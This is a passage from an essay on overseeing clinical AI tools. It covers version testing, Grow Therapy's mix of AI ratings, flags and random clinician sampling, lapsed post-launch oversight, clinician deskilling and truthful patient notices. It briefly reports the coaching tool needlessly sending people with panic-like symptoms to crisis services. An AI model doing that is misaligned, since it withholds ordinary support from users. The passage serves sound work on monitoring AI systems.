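The hospital should therefore run each new version on a fixed set of past cases with agreed answers before it goes live. This takes little clinician time, because experts need to review only the answers that changed. If the new version makes different kinds of errors, the hospital should retest its clinicians with new planted errors. Contracts should require the vendor to announce updates and keep the old version available during testing. If that is impossible, a sensible fallback is Liu and Liu's proposal to downgrade or suspend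 an action when its supporting conditions fail.

Scult and colleagues describe a similar routine for Grow Therapy's coaching tool, which clients have used in more than 350,000 conversations. The company tests new versions on simulated conversations and then compares them with the current version in use. An AI rates every conversation, and clinicians review those with safety alerts or low ratings, a larger share of the unusually long ones, and a random sample of the rest. The random sample is essential because it can catch problems that the automatic flags miss. Clinicians found, for example, that the system was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services unnecessarily. The tool doesn't prescribe or adjust treatment, so its record doesn't show that sampling alone would be safe for drug doses.

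### Oversight and skill after launch

Hospitals may lose interest once a tool is running. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool after launch. Studies sometimes leave out arrangements that exist, so some of these tools may have had oversight. But a hospital can't rely on oversight that has no owner, schedule or budget. Reviewing 50 cases a week at ten minutes each takes more than eight hours, and that time has to be part of someone's job.

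Reviewing clinicians may also lose skills as they rely on AI. Diaz (2026), in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, reports that hospitals adopting AI are introducing safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgment. Losing skill would especially weaken thick approval, because clinicians who no longer choose doses unaided will find it harder to explain why a dose is wrong. They would also be less prepared to work without the tool if the hospital had to switch it off.

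Letting AI handle simple cases could make this worse for trainees. Nolla hopes its app will free dermatologists for complex patients, but doctors learn to recognise complex acne partly by treating ordinary acne. A hospital can have its clinicians treat some patients without AI and test the clinicians each year on cases with no AI advice. If the group's scores fall, the hospital should have them treat more patients without AI before the approval rule depends on skills they have lost.

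### What patients expect

Patients accept AI decisions more readily than many providers assume. In a November Gallup poll, over half of American adults were comfortable with AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions, as long as a clinician could review and override them (Vaidya, 2026, *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*).

A clinician can have the power to override a decision without ever looking at it. Thick approval clearly meets the condition in the poll. Thin approval meets it formally, though patients might be disappointed to learn how little the clinician had considered. Under Utah's weekly sampling, most patients would get a prescription that no physician had reviewed, which many of them probably don't expect.

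Hospitals should tell patients which rule applies to their treatment. A notice should say "Your doctor checked this dose against your latest results" only if the doctor did so. For a system like Utah's in its last stage, an accurate notice would be "An AI system chose this treatment, and doctors check a sample of its prescriptions each week." Patients who would rather have a doctor decide should be able to ask for one before they start treatment.
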